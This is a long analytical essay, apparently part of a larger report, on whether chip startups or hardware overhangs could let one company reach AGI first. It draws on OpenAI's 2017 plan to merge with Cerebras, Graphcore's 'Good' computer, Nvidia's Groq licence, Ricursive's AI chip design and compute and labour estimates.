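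An inventor without money is in a weaker position, because some of the cloud companies that could supply the chips have their own AI laboratories. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. A small team that asked Google for 100,000 chips might end up working for Google, and AGI would then still first run inside a large company.

The supply of chips to buy may also shrink. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world total triples. They would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then neither could grow much by outbidding other buyers, although each would already have an enormous stock.

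### Software that improves in small steps

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, makes a more basic objection. Almost all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, and this rarely causes a sudden change. A better audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, the chips that could run 100,000 copies of the first AGI would probably already be running 100,000 copies of something nearly as good. AI Impacts concludes that copying can enlarge an existing jump in ability but can't produce one.

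Similarly, if more chips make a weaker AI noticeably better, companies will have used them to improve it well before AGI arrives. A large stock of chips could have had no good use until then only if earlier systems were unable to benefit from it.

Shulman and Sandberg's late scenario includes such a jump, since they imagined a rare insight ending long periods of disappointment. So the disagreement is the same one Yudkowsky and Christiano had about whether a system that lacks the last insight is nearly as useful as one that has it. The record up to 2026 supports AI Impacts' view. Google needed only six weeks to come within a few points of GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI's rivals had chips and nearly equal software to run on them. A later insight could still work on existing chips and leave all current models far behind.

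### Busy chips in 2026

A large stock of idle hardware is hard to find in 2026. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, when it should have fallen if hardware had been piling up while everyone waited for an idea. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the rise. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) had expected high-speed memory and the packaging that connects it to processors to limit the growth of chip production.

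But AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang to include any chips that someone can divert to running powerful AI, even chips already in use. OpenAI, for example, could switch the half of its compute that serves customers to running AIs that do research, without buying more chips.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how much labour this would supply. In autumn 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which could do about 10^25 operations a day. A common guess for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, which would make OpenAI's chips equal to around 100,000 brains. (That happens to be the number of copies in the invented example.)

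Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work. An eight-hour day of work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5's daily output matches the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. A second method, based on how fast people think, gave 80 million. Combining the two methods produced a median of 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can already do, so it measures hardware and doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

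Even the low end is far more than the ten copies that Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning would suggest for an early arrival. They expected the first human-level AI to need most of a large machine to run. Companies have bought enormous numbers of chips to train models, test ideas and serve customers, and one running copy needs very few of them. If an AGI needed as few chips to run as GPT-5, there could be a large overhang even if it arrived early and chips were scarce.

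Running the copies might not be that cheap. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they use more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies at once. The 7 million copies would fall to 70,000, and the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. A rival would then have more time to respond, at least until someone made the model more efficient.

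Diverting chips to research would also lose OpenAI income from its customers, which helps pay for the next chips. The new AI researchers would need hardware for their experiments too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if AI researchers' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a laboratory limited by experimental compute should run no AI researchers and use the chips for experiments. Dean projected that a leading company automating its research in 2027 would use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and about 35% for their experiments. On that projection, a laboratory with spare chips would run out of compute for experiments long before it ran out of compute for more copies of its AI researchers.

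## OpenAI's 2017 plan to merge with the chip startup Cerebras

In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 staff and no product, and it was already short of compute for its experiments. Its leaders considered merging with Cerebras, a California startup trying to build a chip the size of a dinner plate. Their emails are public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, later sued it. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* adds others from the court case. The record is incomplete because OpenAI selected its emails to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, and both collections contain redactions.

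### From people to machines

When Sam Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk in June 2015, he wanted to start with seven to ten people. In early 2016, its leaders worried mostly about salaries. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 a year, and one researcher it hoped to hire was earning $800,000 at Facebook. Musk told Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, to offer more.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became chief scientist, agreed that people mattered most. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas, and that computers might also be too slow, though there was no way to tell. He wrote that powerful ideas came from top people, and that big clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role". OpenAI did look for cheap computing, and that September Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10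 million. Microsoft also agreed to drop a clause that would have required OpenAI to promote its products.

By 12 June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and thought running many experiments at once was much less useful.

Sutskever thought university laboratories had been able to compete with Google because, until recently, Google's extra machines only allowed it to run more small experiments. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) on one job. Facebook's researchers, for example, trained an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs and got an almost proportional gain in speed. If 100 machines can share a job, a laboratory can spend ten days on one experiment of 1,000 machine-days instead of 100 experiments of ten machine-days each. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a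 competitive laboratory needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

OpenAI was seeing this in its own work on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Its program learned by playing against versions of itself, and it improved as the researchers added computers. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the neural networks were tiny and the program was only learning a simplified one-against-one game. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

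He explained his reasoning in an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep all the details in their heads, and if it takes less time, they just use a bigger model. He concluded that hardware speed limits what researchers can discover, just as physicists can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small by being clever.

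Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another. But he now expected researchers to find them once they had the hardware to run the right experiments, which makes hardware the bottleneck for finding those ideas.

Sutskever's 95% should be treated with caution because he gave no calculation for it and was writing to the man he hoped would pay for the chips. In the July email he also described OpenAI as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", and planned to grow it to 200 staff by January 2020. Trial runs also remained important. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, though many of the trials may have been big experiments of the kind Sutskever had in mind.

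In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk he strongly suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He said the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, and anyone could quickly copy an improvement from a published paper. He thought OpenAI might therefore be helping Google for free, since Google could use the same ideas at a much larger scale. His argument about copying applies only to published ideas, and Sutskever had already written in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

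### AGI for under $10 billion

OpenAI had 600 GPUs in July 2017, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he saw reason to believe that AGI would ultimately require less than $10 billion in hardware spending.

He was counting on deep-learning hardware becoming ten times faster every year for four or five years, a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. In as little as four years, he thought, an overnight experiment might use so much compute that, with the right algorithm, the staff would have a real chance of waking up to AGI. He allowed another two to four years to find the algorithm, so AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025. He also wrongly expected robotics to be completely solved by 2020.

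OpenAI spent more than $10 billion before anyone there claimed to have reached AGI. Its research compute budgets for 2024 and 2025 totaled about $14 billion, and its supply contract with Cerebras alone is now worth more than $20 billion. But Sutskever's $10 billion figure looks more accurate as an estimate for a single cluster. GPT-6 Astra was trained on roughly 100,000 chips, which would cost $6 billion at an assumed $60,000 each, including servers and networking. Most of OpenAI's money has gone on experiments, earlier models and serving customers, and if Astra isn't AGI, the cost of reaching it is still rising.

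### A chip made from a whole wafer

A chip factory normally prints many copies of a design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart. Before Cerebras, the largest known chip measured about 840 square millimetres. Large models need many such chips, and moving data between them through cables and switches is much slower than moving it within one chip. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece. According to its listing prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), its current chip measures 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200, and has 900,000 processor cores.

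To make one chip from a whole wafer, Cerebras had to connect regions that factories had always printed as separate chips. It also had to deal with the defects that every wafer has. A manufacturer of small chips can usually throw away the few that are defective, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. It therefore builds in spare parts and routes data around the broken ones.

The design is especially good at running trained models quickly. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so it often spends more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside its cores, and this memory can deliver data 2,625 times as fast as the memory in a B200 package. Cerebras claims that open models respond up to 15 times faster on its systems than on leading GPU systems.

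But 44 gigabytes isn't much for a frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 23 wafers to hold them all in on-chip memory.

In 2017, OpenAI wanted Cerebras's chips for training. One huge chip might do the work of a cluster without the slow connections between machines, which Sutskever wanted for big, fast experiments.

### The merger proposal

The July email listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. Someone whose name is redacted had said he could build a four-chip card within two years. Sutskever thought enough of these cards would put OpenAI almost level with Google, which he estimated had about 100,000 GPUs in one research group. He considered the Cerebras design far better. If the chips were real, he wrote, exclusive access to them would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone.

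Exclusivity was important because OpenAI had little money, and Google could always outspend it on chips that anyone could buy. If OpenAI alone could use the best chip, it might lead the field as a small non-profit, even if hardware were what limited progress.

On 13 July Brockman and Musk discussed a "reverse merger." The term usually means that the company being bought ends up in control, but it isn't clear from the messages who would have controlled whom. A week later Sutskever's list of upcoming tasks included designing a for-profit structure, negotiating merger terms with Cerebras and examining the company more closely.

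The next day Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing both AI research and hardware from 2018, and later become a government project, for which he wrote question marks instead of a date. He gave no reasons for the last stage in the published part of the email. Since he was answering Musk's warning about China, he may have thought that only a state could protect the technology.

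On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk said it was time for the next step. Over the following weeks, he and the other founders negotiated the terms of a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, noted that Brockman and Sutskever were confident about the software but not the hardware, which they hoped Musk would help with. They thought a data centre alone would cost $100 million. Zilis suggested raising between $200 million and $1 billion at first.

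Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that this could give him absolute control over AGI. They also expected him to buy Cerebras through Tesla, and objected that Tesla's duty to make money for its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission. Musk replied that discussions were over, and OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being.

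OpenAI and Cerebras did not merge. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI execs mused over Cerebras acquisition in 2017* found no reason in the legal filings, and Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras* couldn't establish how far the discussions had gone. The most likely explanation is that the plan depended on a for-profit company and Musk's money, and by late September OpenAI had neither. But the emails come from OpenAI's side, and Cerebras's founders may not have wanted to sell.

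OpenAI was still interested in hardware in January 2018, when Brockman put custom AI hardware first among three things to build within three years, ahead of a huge data centre and the best software team. Musk left the board the next month. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. This carried out half of Brockman's second stage, but not the other half, which involved the hardware company. Capacity Media's *OpenAI, Tesla mulled buying Cerebras* reports that OpenAI relied on Nvidia for its training hardware.

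Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that he had held them at various times, including when OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on the company's chips. The Indian Express reports that he had told colleagues about the shares but hadn't told Musk directly because, he said, Musk was sometimes hard to reach. If he already owned them in July 2017, he stood to gain from the merger he was recommending. Brockman's honesty doesn't affect Sutskever's technical argument, though in 2017 that argument relied on a chip that nobody had delivered yet.

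### What exclusive access would have bought

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, so a company merged in 2017 would have had to pay a chip team for about three years before it got any chips. Cerebras's founders write in the prospectus that nobody knew how to power, cool or package such a large chip, and that they failed for a long time. By the end of 2025 Cerebras had accumulated losses of $905 million, almost as much as the top of the range Zilis suggested raising.

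The merger might still have been worth it if the chips were much better for training. Cerebras says many customers have trained models more than ten times faster than on leading GPU systems of the same generation. OpenAI could also have influenced the chips' design and been the demanding customer Cerebras lacked, since Cerebras's founders admit that the early systems struggled to find a market.

Cerebras's systems were on sale from 2020, so OpenAI didn't need to own the company to try them. OpenAI still trained its models on Nvidia's chips, and when it later signed a large contract with Cerebras, it was for running models. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated in 2017 how much the chip would help with big experiments. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI already had software for Nvidia's chips and switching to new hardware takes a lot of work.

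### OpenAI as a customer

The first OpenAI model to run on Cerebras hardware was gpt-oss-120B, in August 2025. It is an open-weight model, meaning that OpenAI published its parameters for others to run and adapt. Cerebras reported in its announcement that the model produced 3,000 tokens per second.

OpenAI committed to a much larger purchase on Christmas Eve 2025, which The Information notes was also the day of Nvidia's deal for the chip startup Groq. When OpenAI and Cerebras announced their agreement in January 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* put its value at more than $10 billion. The prospectus later gave a figure of more than $20 billion. Cerebras is to supply 750 megawatts of computing capacity, measured by the power the data centres draw, and the two companies will design future models and chips together.

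OpenAI also gained some of an owner's influence. It lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, and it can cancel part or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late. Cerebras can't sell certain products and services to competitors named in the contract. OpenAI could also receive a stake of up to about 10%, and Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) points out that it can earn much of that stake without spending the full $20 billion.

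| | Merger idea, 2017 | Supply agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's role | Part of the same company as Cerebras | Customer and lender, with a possible 10% stake |
| Main use of the chips | Big, fast experiments | Fast answers from finished models |
| Rivals' access | None | Limits on sales to named competitors |
| State of the technology | No system delivered yet | Third generation in production |

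The contract helped Cerebras go public. When Cerebras first filed for a stock market listing in 2024, the US government scrutinised its business ties, according to Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. Investors were also uneasy about how much of its revenue came from Abu Dhabi. Even in 2025, the technology group G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi supplied 86% of its $510 million in revenue. The OpenAI contract gave the company another source of future income. In May 2026, Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising about $5.5 billion before costs.

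By November the shares had fallen to 47% below that price. They jumped more than 17% on 12 November, after Cerebras reported third-quarter results. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) gives adjusted revenue of $230.9 million for the quarter, up 70% from a year earlier, and a forecast of $940 million to $960 million for all of 2026. Cerebras also had contracts for $26.1 billion of future work, most of it under the OpenAI agreement. That total equals about 27 years of revenue at the 2026 rate.

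Cerebras has started to find other large customers. Microsoft has signed a cloud deal, and Oracle and Amazon plan to offer Cerebras systems from their own data centres. The company also works with the chip maker AMD, and its cloud now uses AMD's graphics processors to read users' prompts, so Cerebras doesn't use its own wafers for everything.

### Owner of AGI or supplier

Cerebras depends on OpenAI much more than the reverse. If their agreement ended, Cerebras would lose most of its expected income, while OpenAI would lose a fast service for some of its products. Cerebras's cloud and services business, which includes the OpenAI contract, brought in $144.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $580 million a year. Even if all of that came from OpenAI, it would equal only 6% of the $9 billion that OpenAI projected for research compute in 2025, and OpenAI spends a lot more on serving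 customers.

A chip startup could in principle keep its best chips and build AGI itself. Cerebras employs people who train models for customers, so it has some of the necessary skills. But its entire 2026 revenue will be about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research compute budget. To compete, it would have to divert chips from paying customers, and it has already promised OpenAI more than it can deliver on time. The German report *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* says the company is behind schedule on that contract because it lacks data centres.

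Merging with a laboratory would have avoided this conflict, because the chip team and the researchers would have shared a budget and a goal. A merger is still the most plausible way for a chip startup to own AGI, but it works only if the laboratory can pay for years of chip development as well as its own research. OpenAI couldn't afford both in 2017, and by the time it could, it could get much of what it wanted from Cerebras through a contract.

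Owning the chip design also wouldn't solve Cerebras's current problem, which is a shortage of capacity. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster version of its GPT-5.6 Sol service. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that his company didn't have the capacity for a broad launch and that the whole industry was short of data centres. A better chip gets more computing out of each data centre, but OpenAI would still have needed data centres to house the chips.

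## Chip startups as a route to AGI: Graphcore, Groq and Ricursive

Cerebras became a supplier to the laboratory that had once considered buying it. Graphcore, a British chip designer, had a more ambitious plan and announced in March 2022 that by 2024 it would deliver a computer with more capacity than the human brain.

### Graphcore's ultra-intelligence machine

Graphcore's founders, Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, named a planned computer after Jack Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Good had imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design an even better one. In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, Toon and Knowles (2022) promised more than 10 exaflops (10^19 operations a second), up to four petabytes of memory and room for models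 with 500 trillion parameters, for about $120 million.

Knowles based the target on the human brain. According to AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, ‘Good’ Computer* (2022), he said the brain has about 100 billion neurons and hundreds of trillions of connections, while the largest AI models at the time had around a trillion parameters. He concluded that a machine 100 to 1,000 times bigger could hold more information than a brain, which might make ultra-intelligent AI possible. He admitted that Graphcore didn't know exactly what it would take.

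A machine that can store such a model can't necessarily train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If a 500-trillion-parameter model uses all its parameters on every token, a trillion tokens would take:

6 × (5 × 10^14) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^27 operations

At 10 exaflops, training on a trillion tokens would take nine and a half years at full speed, and a trillion tokens is a small training set by current standards. A model that used only a few of its parameters at a time would train much faster. Even so, Graphcore was promising a machine that could hold a brain-sized network, and someone else would have had to work out how to make the network intelligent.

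That someone would probably have been a customer, because Graphcore planned to sell the Good computer to several buyers. But the company was struggling to sell its existing chips. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports sales of $2.7 million in 2022 and a pre-tax loss of $205 million. A single Good computer would have brought in 44 times as much as all of its 2022 sales.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, instead bought the whole of Graphcore. Toon (2024) announced the sale on 11 July 2024 in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $600 million, and Toon said only that one of the figures, $500 million, was wrong. Sources cited in Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) said the price was less than the nearly $700 million that investors had put in. Investors had valued Graphcore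 at $2.8 billion in late 2020, according to AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (2024).

SoftBank still talks about AGI. In CRN's *SoftBank Acquires Chip Designer Graphcore On ‘Journey’ To Artificial General Intelligence*, a partner at its investment arm calls new chips "essential in the AGI journey". In April 2026 SoftBank invested another $457 million in Graphcore, and Digital Today reports that more should follow this year. That is a lot compared with Graphcore's past sales, but Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much in about nine hours.

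### Groq and Nvidia's $17 billion licence

Groq, a California startup, had a narrower aim and a more useful chip. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which depends more on fast memory. ServeTheHome (2026) describes Nvidia's graphics processors as great at reading and so-so at generating. Groq's chip, which it calls a language processing unit, speeds up generation by putting fast memory on the chip itself, as Cerebras's wafer does.

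The fast memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each Groq chip can't hold much. The latest version holds 500 megabytes, just over twice as much as the first, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026). A trillion-parameter model that fits on 23 Cerebras wafers would need 2,000 Groq chips. Many new models are a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token but has to keep them all in memory. More Than Moore thinks the small memory had made large installations too inefficient in tokens per watt unless Groq had a specific customer in mind.

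Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq still exists as a separate company with its own cloud service, but its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia. The press put the deal at $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives lower figures from Nvidia's annual report, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. That total of $17 billion is about two and a half times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Absorbs Another Rival for $20B, Boosting Decentralized AI*.

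Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. Accountants include the value of an acquired team in goodwill, so Nvidia seems to have paid mainly for the people and for what it hoped to do with them.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of 256 Groq chips to work alongside its own graphics processors, as CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reports. Groq's engineers must have done most of the work before the deal three months earlier, since no one develops a chip that quickly. Groq had a technical advantage, and within a year any laboratory with enough money could order a product that included it.

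### Ricursive and chips designed by AI

Ricursive Intelligence wants AI to design the chips that AI runs on. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the AlphaChip project at Google. AlphaChip handles floor planning, the step in which engineers decide where each component goes on the silicon. One block of a chip can have millions of components, and a bad layout makes the wires longer and wastes power. AlphaChip learns by trial and error and improves with each block it lays out.

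In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, founders Goldie and Mirhoseini describe how Google came to use AlphaChip. Sequoia led Ricursive's first funding round, so the podcast presents the company's own case. Google's chip engineers were sceptical at first, even angry, because the researchers had optimised a measure of wire length that only academics used. Goldie and Mirhoseini then brought them new results every week for about two years. Some of AlphaChip's layouts were curved or shaped like donuts, which a human designer would have found too complicated or too risky. Google eventually used AlphaChip in four generations of its TPU, its own AI chip.

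Other specialists disputed AlphaChip's results. When the interviewer asked what was valid in the criticism, neither Mirhoseini nor Goldie named anything. Mirhoseini said that AI always gets this reaction when it enters a new field, and Goldie said the people who were upset had developed the earlier methods. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is better evidence for the tool than either answer, but AlphaChip handles only one step of chip design. Ricursive wants to automate the whole process, and at the time of the interview the company was a few weeks old and had no product.

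Goldie and Mirhoseini call chip design the bottleneck for AI. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that an advanced chip takes 18 to 36 months to design and that the most advanced ones cost $600 million to $650 million, more than half of it for human labour. AI methods change faster than that, so chip designers have to guess what models will need two or three years ahead. If a design took days, engineers could develop the model and the chip together.

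Design may already be getting faster without Ricursive. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reports that OpenAI's first chip took nine months to develop, though the two companies gave few details and it isn't clear which stages they counted. Faster design also doesn't give a chip maker more factory space or memory, the two things the industry is short of in 2026. A better design does get more computing out of each wafer, which is worth more when wafers are scarce. So Ricursive could relieve the shortage somewhat, but calling chip design "the bottleneck" is too strong.

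Ricursive describes itself as a frontier AI laboratory for chip design, and its founders say they believe in AGI. But the first customers they have in mind are the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek. Later, they want any company with enough work for a custom chip to be able to get one without employing hundreds of designers. If that works, good chip designs will become easier to get, and owning one will be less of an advantage in a race to AGI.

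### Why chip firms sell to everyone

A chip company usually needs at least two years to get from a design to chips in quantity, and in that time its customers can change their minds about what they want to run. Graphcore planned for models with 500 trillion parameters, but in 2026 Nvidia used a model with two trillion to illustrate what its Groq racks could earn from very large models. A startup that built a chip for its own AGI project would depend entirely on one prediction, whereas a chip maker with many customers can survive a wrong guess about one of them.

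The startup would also need the same factories and memory makers as its rivals. TSMC in Taiwan made Graphcore's chips, and Samsung makes the new Groq ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and that the latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. No startup can outbid Nvidia for these supplies. Groq's design avoids some of this competition because its memory is on the chip itself. This may have made Groq more valuable to Nvidia, though the need for thousands of chips per model reduces the benefit somewhat.

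Selling to everyone is also very profitable. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit on $115.8 billion of revenue, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Keeping a tenth of its data-centre chips for itself would cost Nvidia about $43 billion a year in sales. The largest cloud companies bought more than half of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and several are designing their own, which they would have good reason to do faster if Nvidia became a competitor.

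Nvidia is much better placed than any chip startup to build AGI. It already trains and publishes the Nemotron family of models. In its filing for the quarter to April, Nvidia (2026) listed $30 billion of commitments to rent cloud computing, mainly for its own research and development, with $7 billion due in each of fiscal 2028 and 2029. Those annual amounts are comparable to the $9 billion OpenAI projected for research compute in 2025, although a lot of Nvidia's research goes into chips and into software for its customers.

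If AGI were close and worth trillions, $43 billion a year would be a small price for getting there first. But Nvidia can profit from AGI more cheaply by owning part of the laboratories. It spent more than $70 billion in its last fiscal year on corporate deals, many of them for shares in partners and customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Critics call some of these deals circular, since Nvidia invests in companies such as OpenAI that then buy its chips. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic. If either company reaches AGI first, Nvidia will own part of it and will probably have sold it the hardware.

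These chip sales also affect how many laboratories can keep competing to build AGI. In August, Nvidia (2026) said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas now several frontier laboratories were growing in parallel. Nvidia was promoting its products, but it does benefit when several laboratories can afford its chips, because a supplier with one dominant customer has to accept that customer's terms. This incentive makes it more likely that several laboratories will reach AGI at about the same time.

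### The two hardware feedback loops

Ricursive's plan is an early version of what Forethought calls the chip technology feedback loop. In this loop, AI takes over the chip industry's research and design work. Better chips make it possible to train better AI and run more copies of it, and those copies design still better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. The extra chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots.

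| | Better chips (chip technology) | More chips (chip production) |
|---|---|---|
| Main delay | Months to bring new techniques into factories, then many months to print enough chips | Years to build new factories |
| Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room to grow before physical limits | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |
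| Countries likely to be important | The US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | The same countries, China, the Gulf states and many others |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation and conflict. They are based on whether doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. If it does, the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. Chip research has easily met this condition in the past, with computing per dollar doubling about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. Forethought expects less from now on because AI would supply only the thinking and chips are getting closer to their physical limits. For factories, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that, as long as raw materials don't become too scarce.

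The delays are harder to avoid. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. Even a very successful launch takes time. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform had the fastest start in the company's history, bringing in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, but that was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Even if Ricursive cut design time from two or three years to a few days, AI developers would still have to wait for the chips to be printed.

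A laboratory can run the software loop on its own staff's work and its own chips, but it can't automate chip technology research by itself. The knowledge is spread over many specialised firms, where experts often pass it on in person, and testing an idea means making something physical. The laboratory would need cooperation from companies in several countries, and any of those companies could ask for something in return. Forethought describes the chip firms' power as indirect because the laboratory would still directly control the AI that did the research. Chip production also depends on mining, construction and energy. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to matter more in production because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules.

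Both loops need AI that can do the work of chip researchers or factory staff, so at full strength they would mostly affect what happens after AGI. Ricursive hopes to get some of the benefit earlier with specialised AI. Even if it succeeds, the better chips would go to whichever laboratories could buy them.

### A chip worth keeping

For a chip startup to get to AGI first, its chip would have to run some decisive method that no other chip could, and the company would have to keep the chip for itself. Strictly speaking, any ordinary digital chip can run any program if it has enough memory and time. So the new chip must be so much better at the method that rivals can't make up the difference by using more chips:

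advantage needed per chip = rival's chips ÷ startup's chips

Suppose a startup makes 10,000 chips. To equal the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was probably using at the end of 2025, each chip would have to match 174 H100s. If each is only ten times as good as an H100, the startup would have less than 6% of OpenAI's computing power.

Researchers also have to find the method before the chip exists, presumably by working on ordinary chips at a small scale, where other laboratories might find it too. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could need little compute, ordinary chips would be good enough, so a special one would give its owner no great advantage.

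Secrecy is also expensive, because a startup that doesn't sell its chips earns no revenue from them. Graphcore lost $205 million in one year even while it was trying to sell its chips. The chips' manufacturer will also know about them, as will any engineer who leaves the startup.

*Europe's AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026) describes several companies trying very different kinds of hardware. Olix, in Britain, wants to compute with light. Researchers have worked on optical computing for decades, but it has been hard to turn their results into processors that a factory can make at a reasonable price. Tendrils, also British, comes closest to offering a new method. It has designed a highly parallel processor and a programming language for it, Vine. The company raised $30 million in November 2026, but it hasn't published independently checked measurements of its hardware's performance.

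Fractile, the best funded of the three, raised $720 million the same month, partly from the British government's Sovereign AI programme. It plans to start selling its first chips and systems in 2027. It places memory directly on top of the processor. Its earlier work used analogue circuits, which calculate with continuous electrical signals instead of digits, but Harold understands that the current design is digital. That probably makes the chip easier to build and sell, but it is also less likely to run something that other digital chips can't.

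Harold discusses these companies mainly as competitors in a growing market for inference, where power use and running costs matter most. Success in that market would make AI models cheaper to run for whoever has the best ones. If one of the chips turned out to run a decisive new method, its makers could keep it only by turning down very large offers. Nvidia paid $17 billion for Groq's team and a non-exclusive licence to a chip whose main advantage is speed at one stage of inference. A frontier laboratory would probably pay more for a chip that could take it to AGI, and AGI would then first appear inside that laboratory.

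## Google: a company with its own chips and its own models

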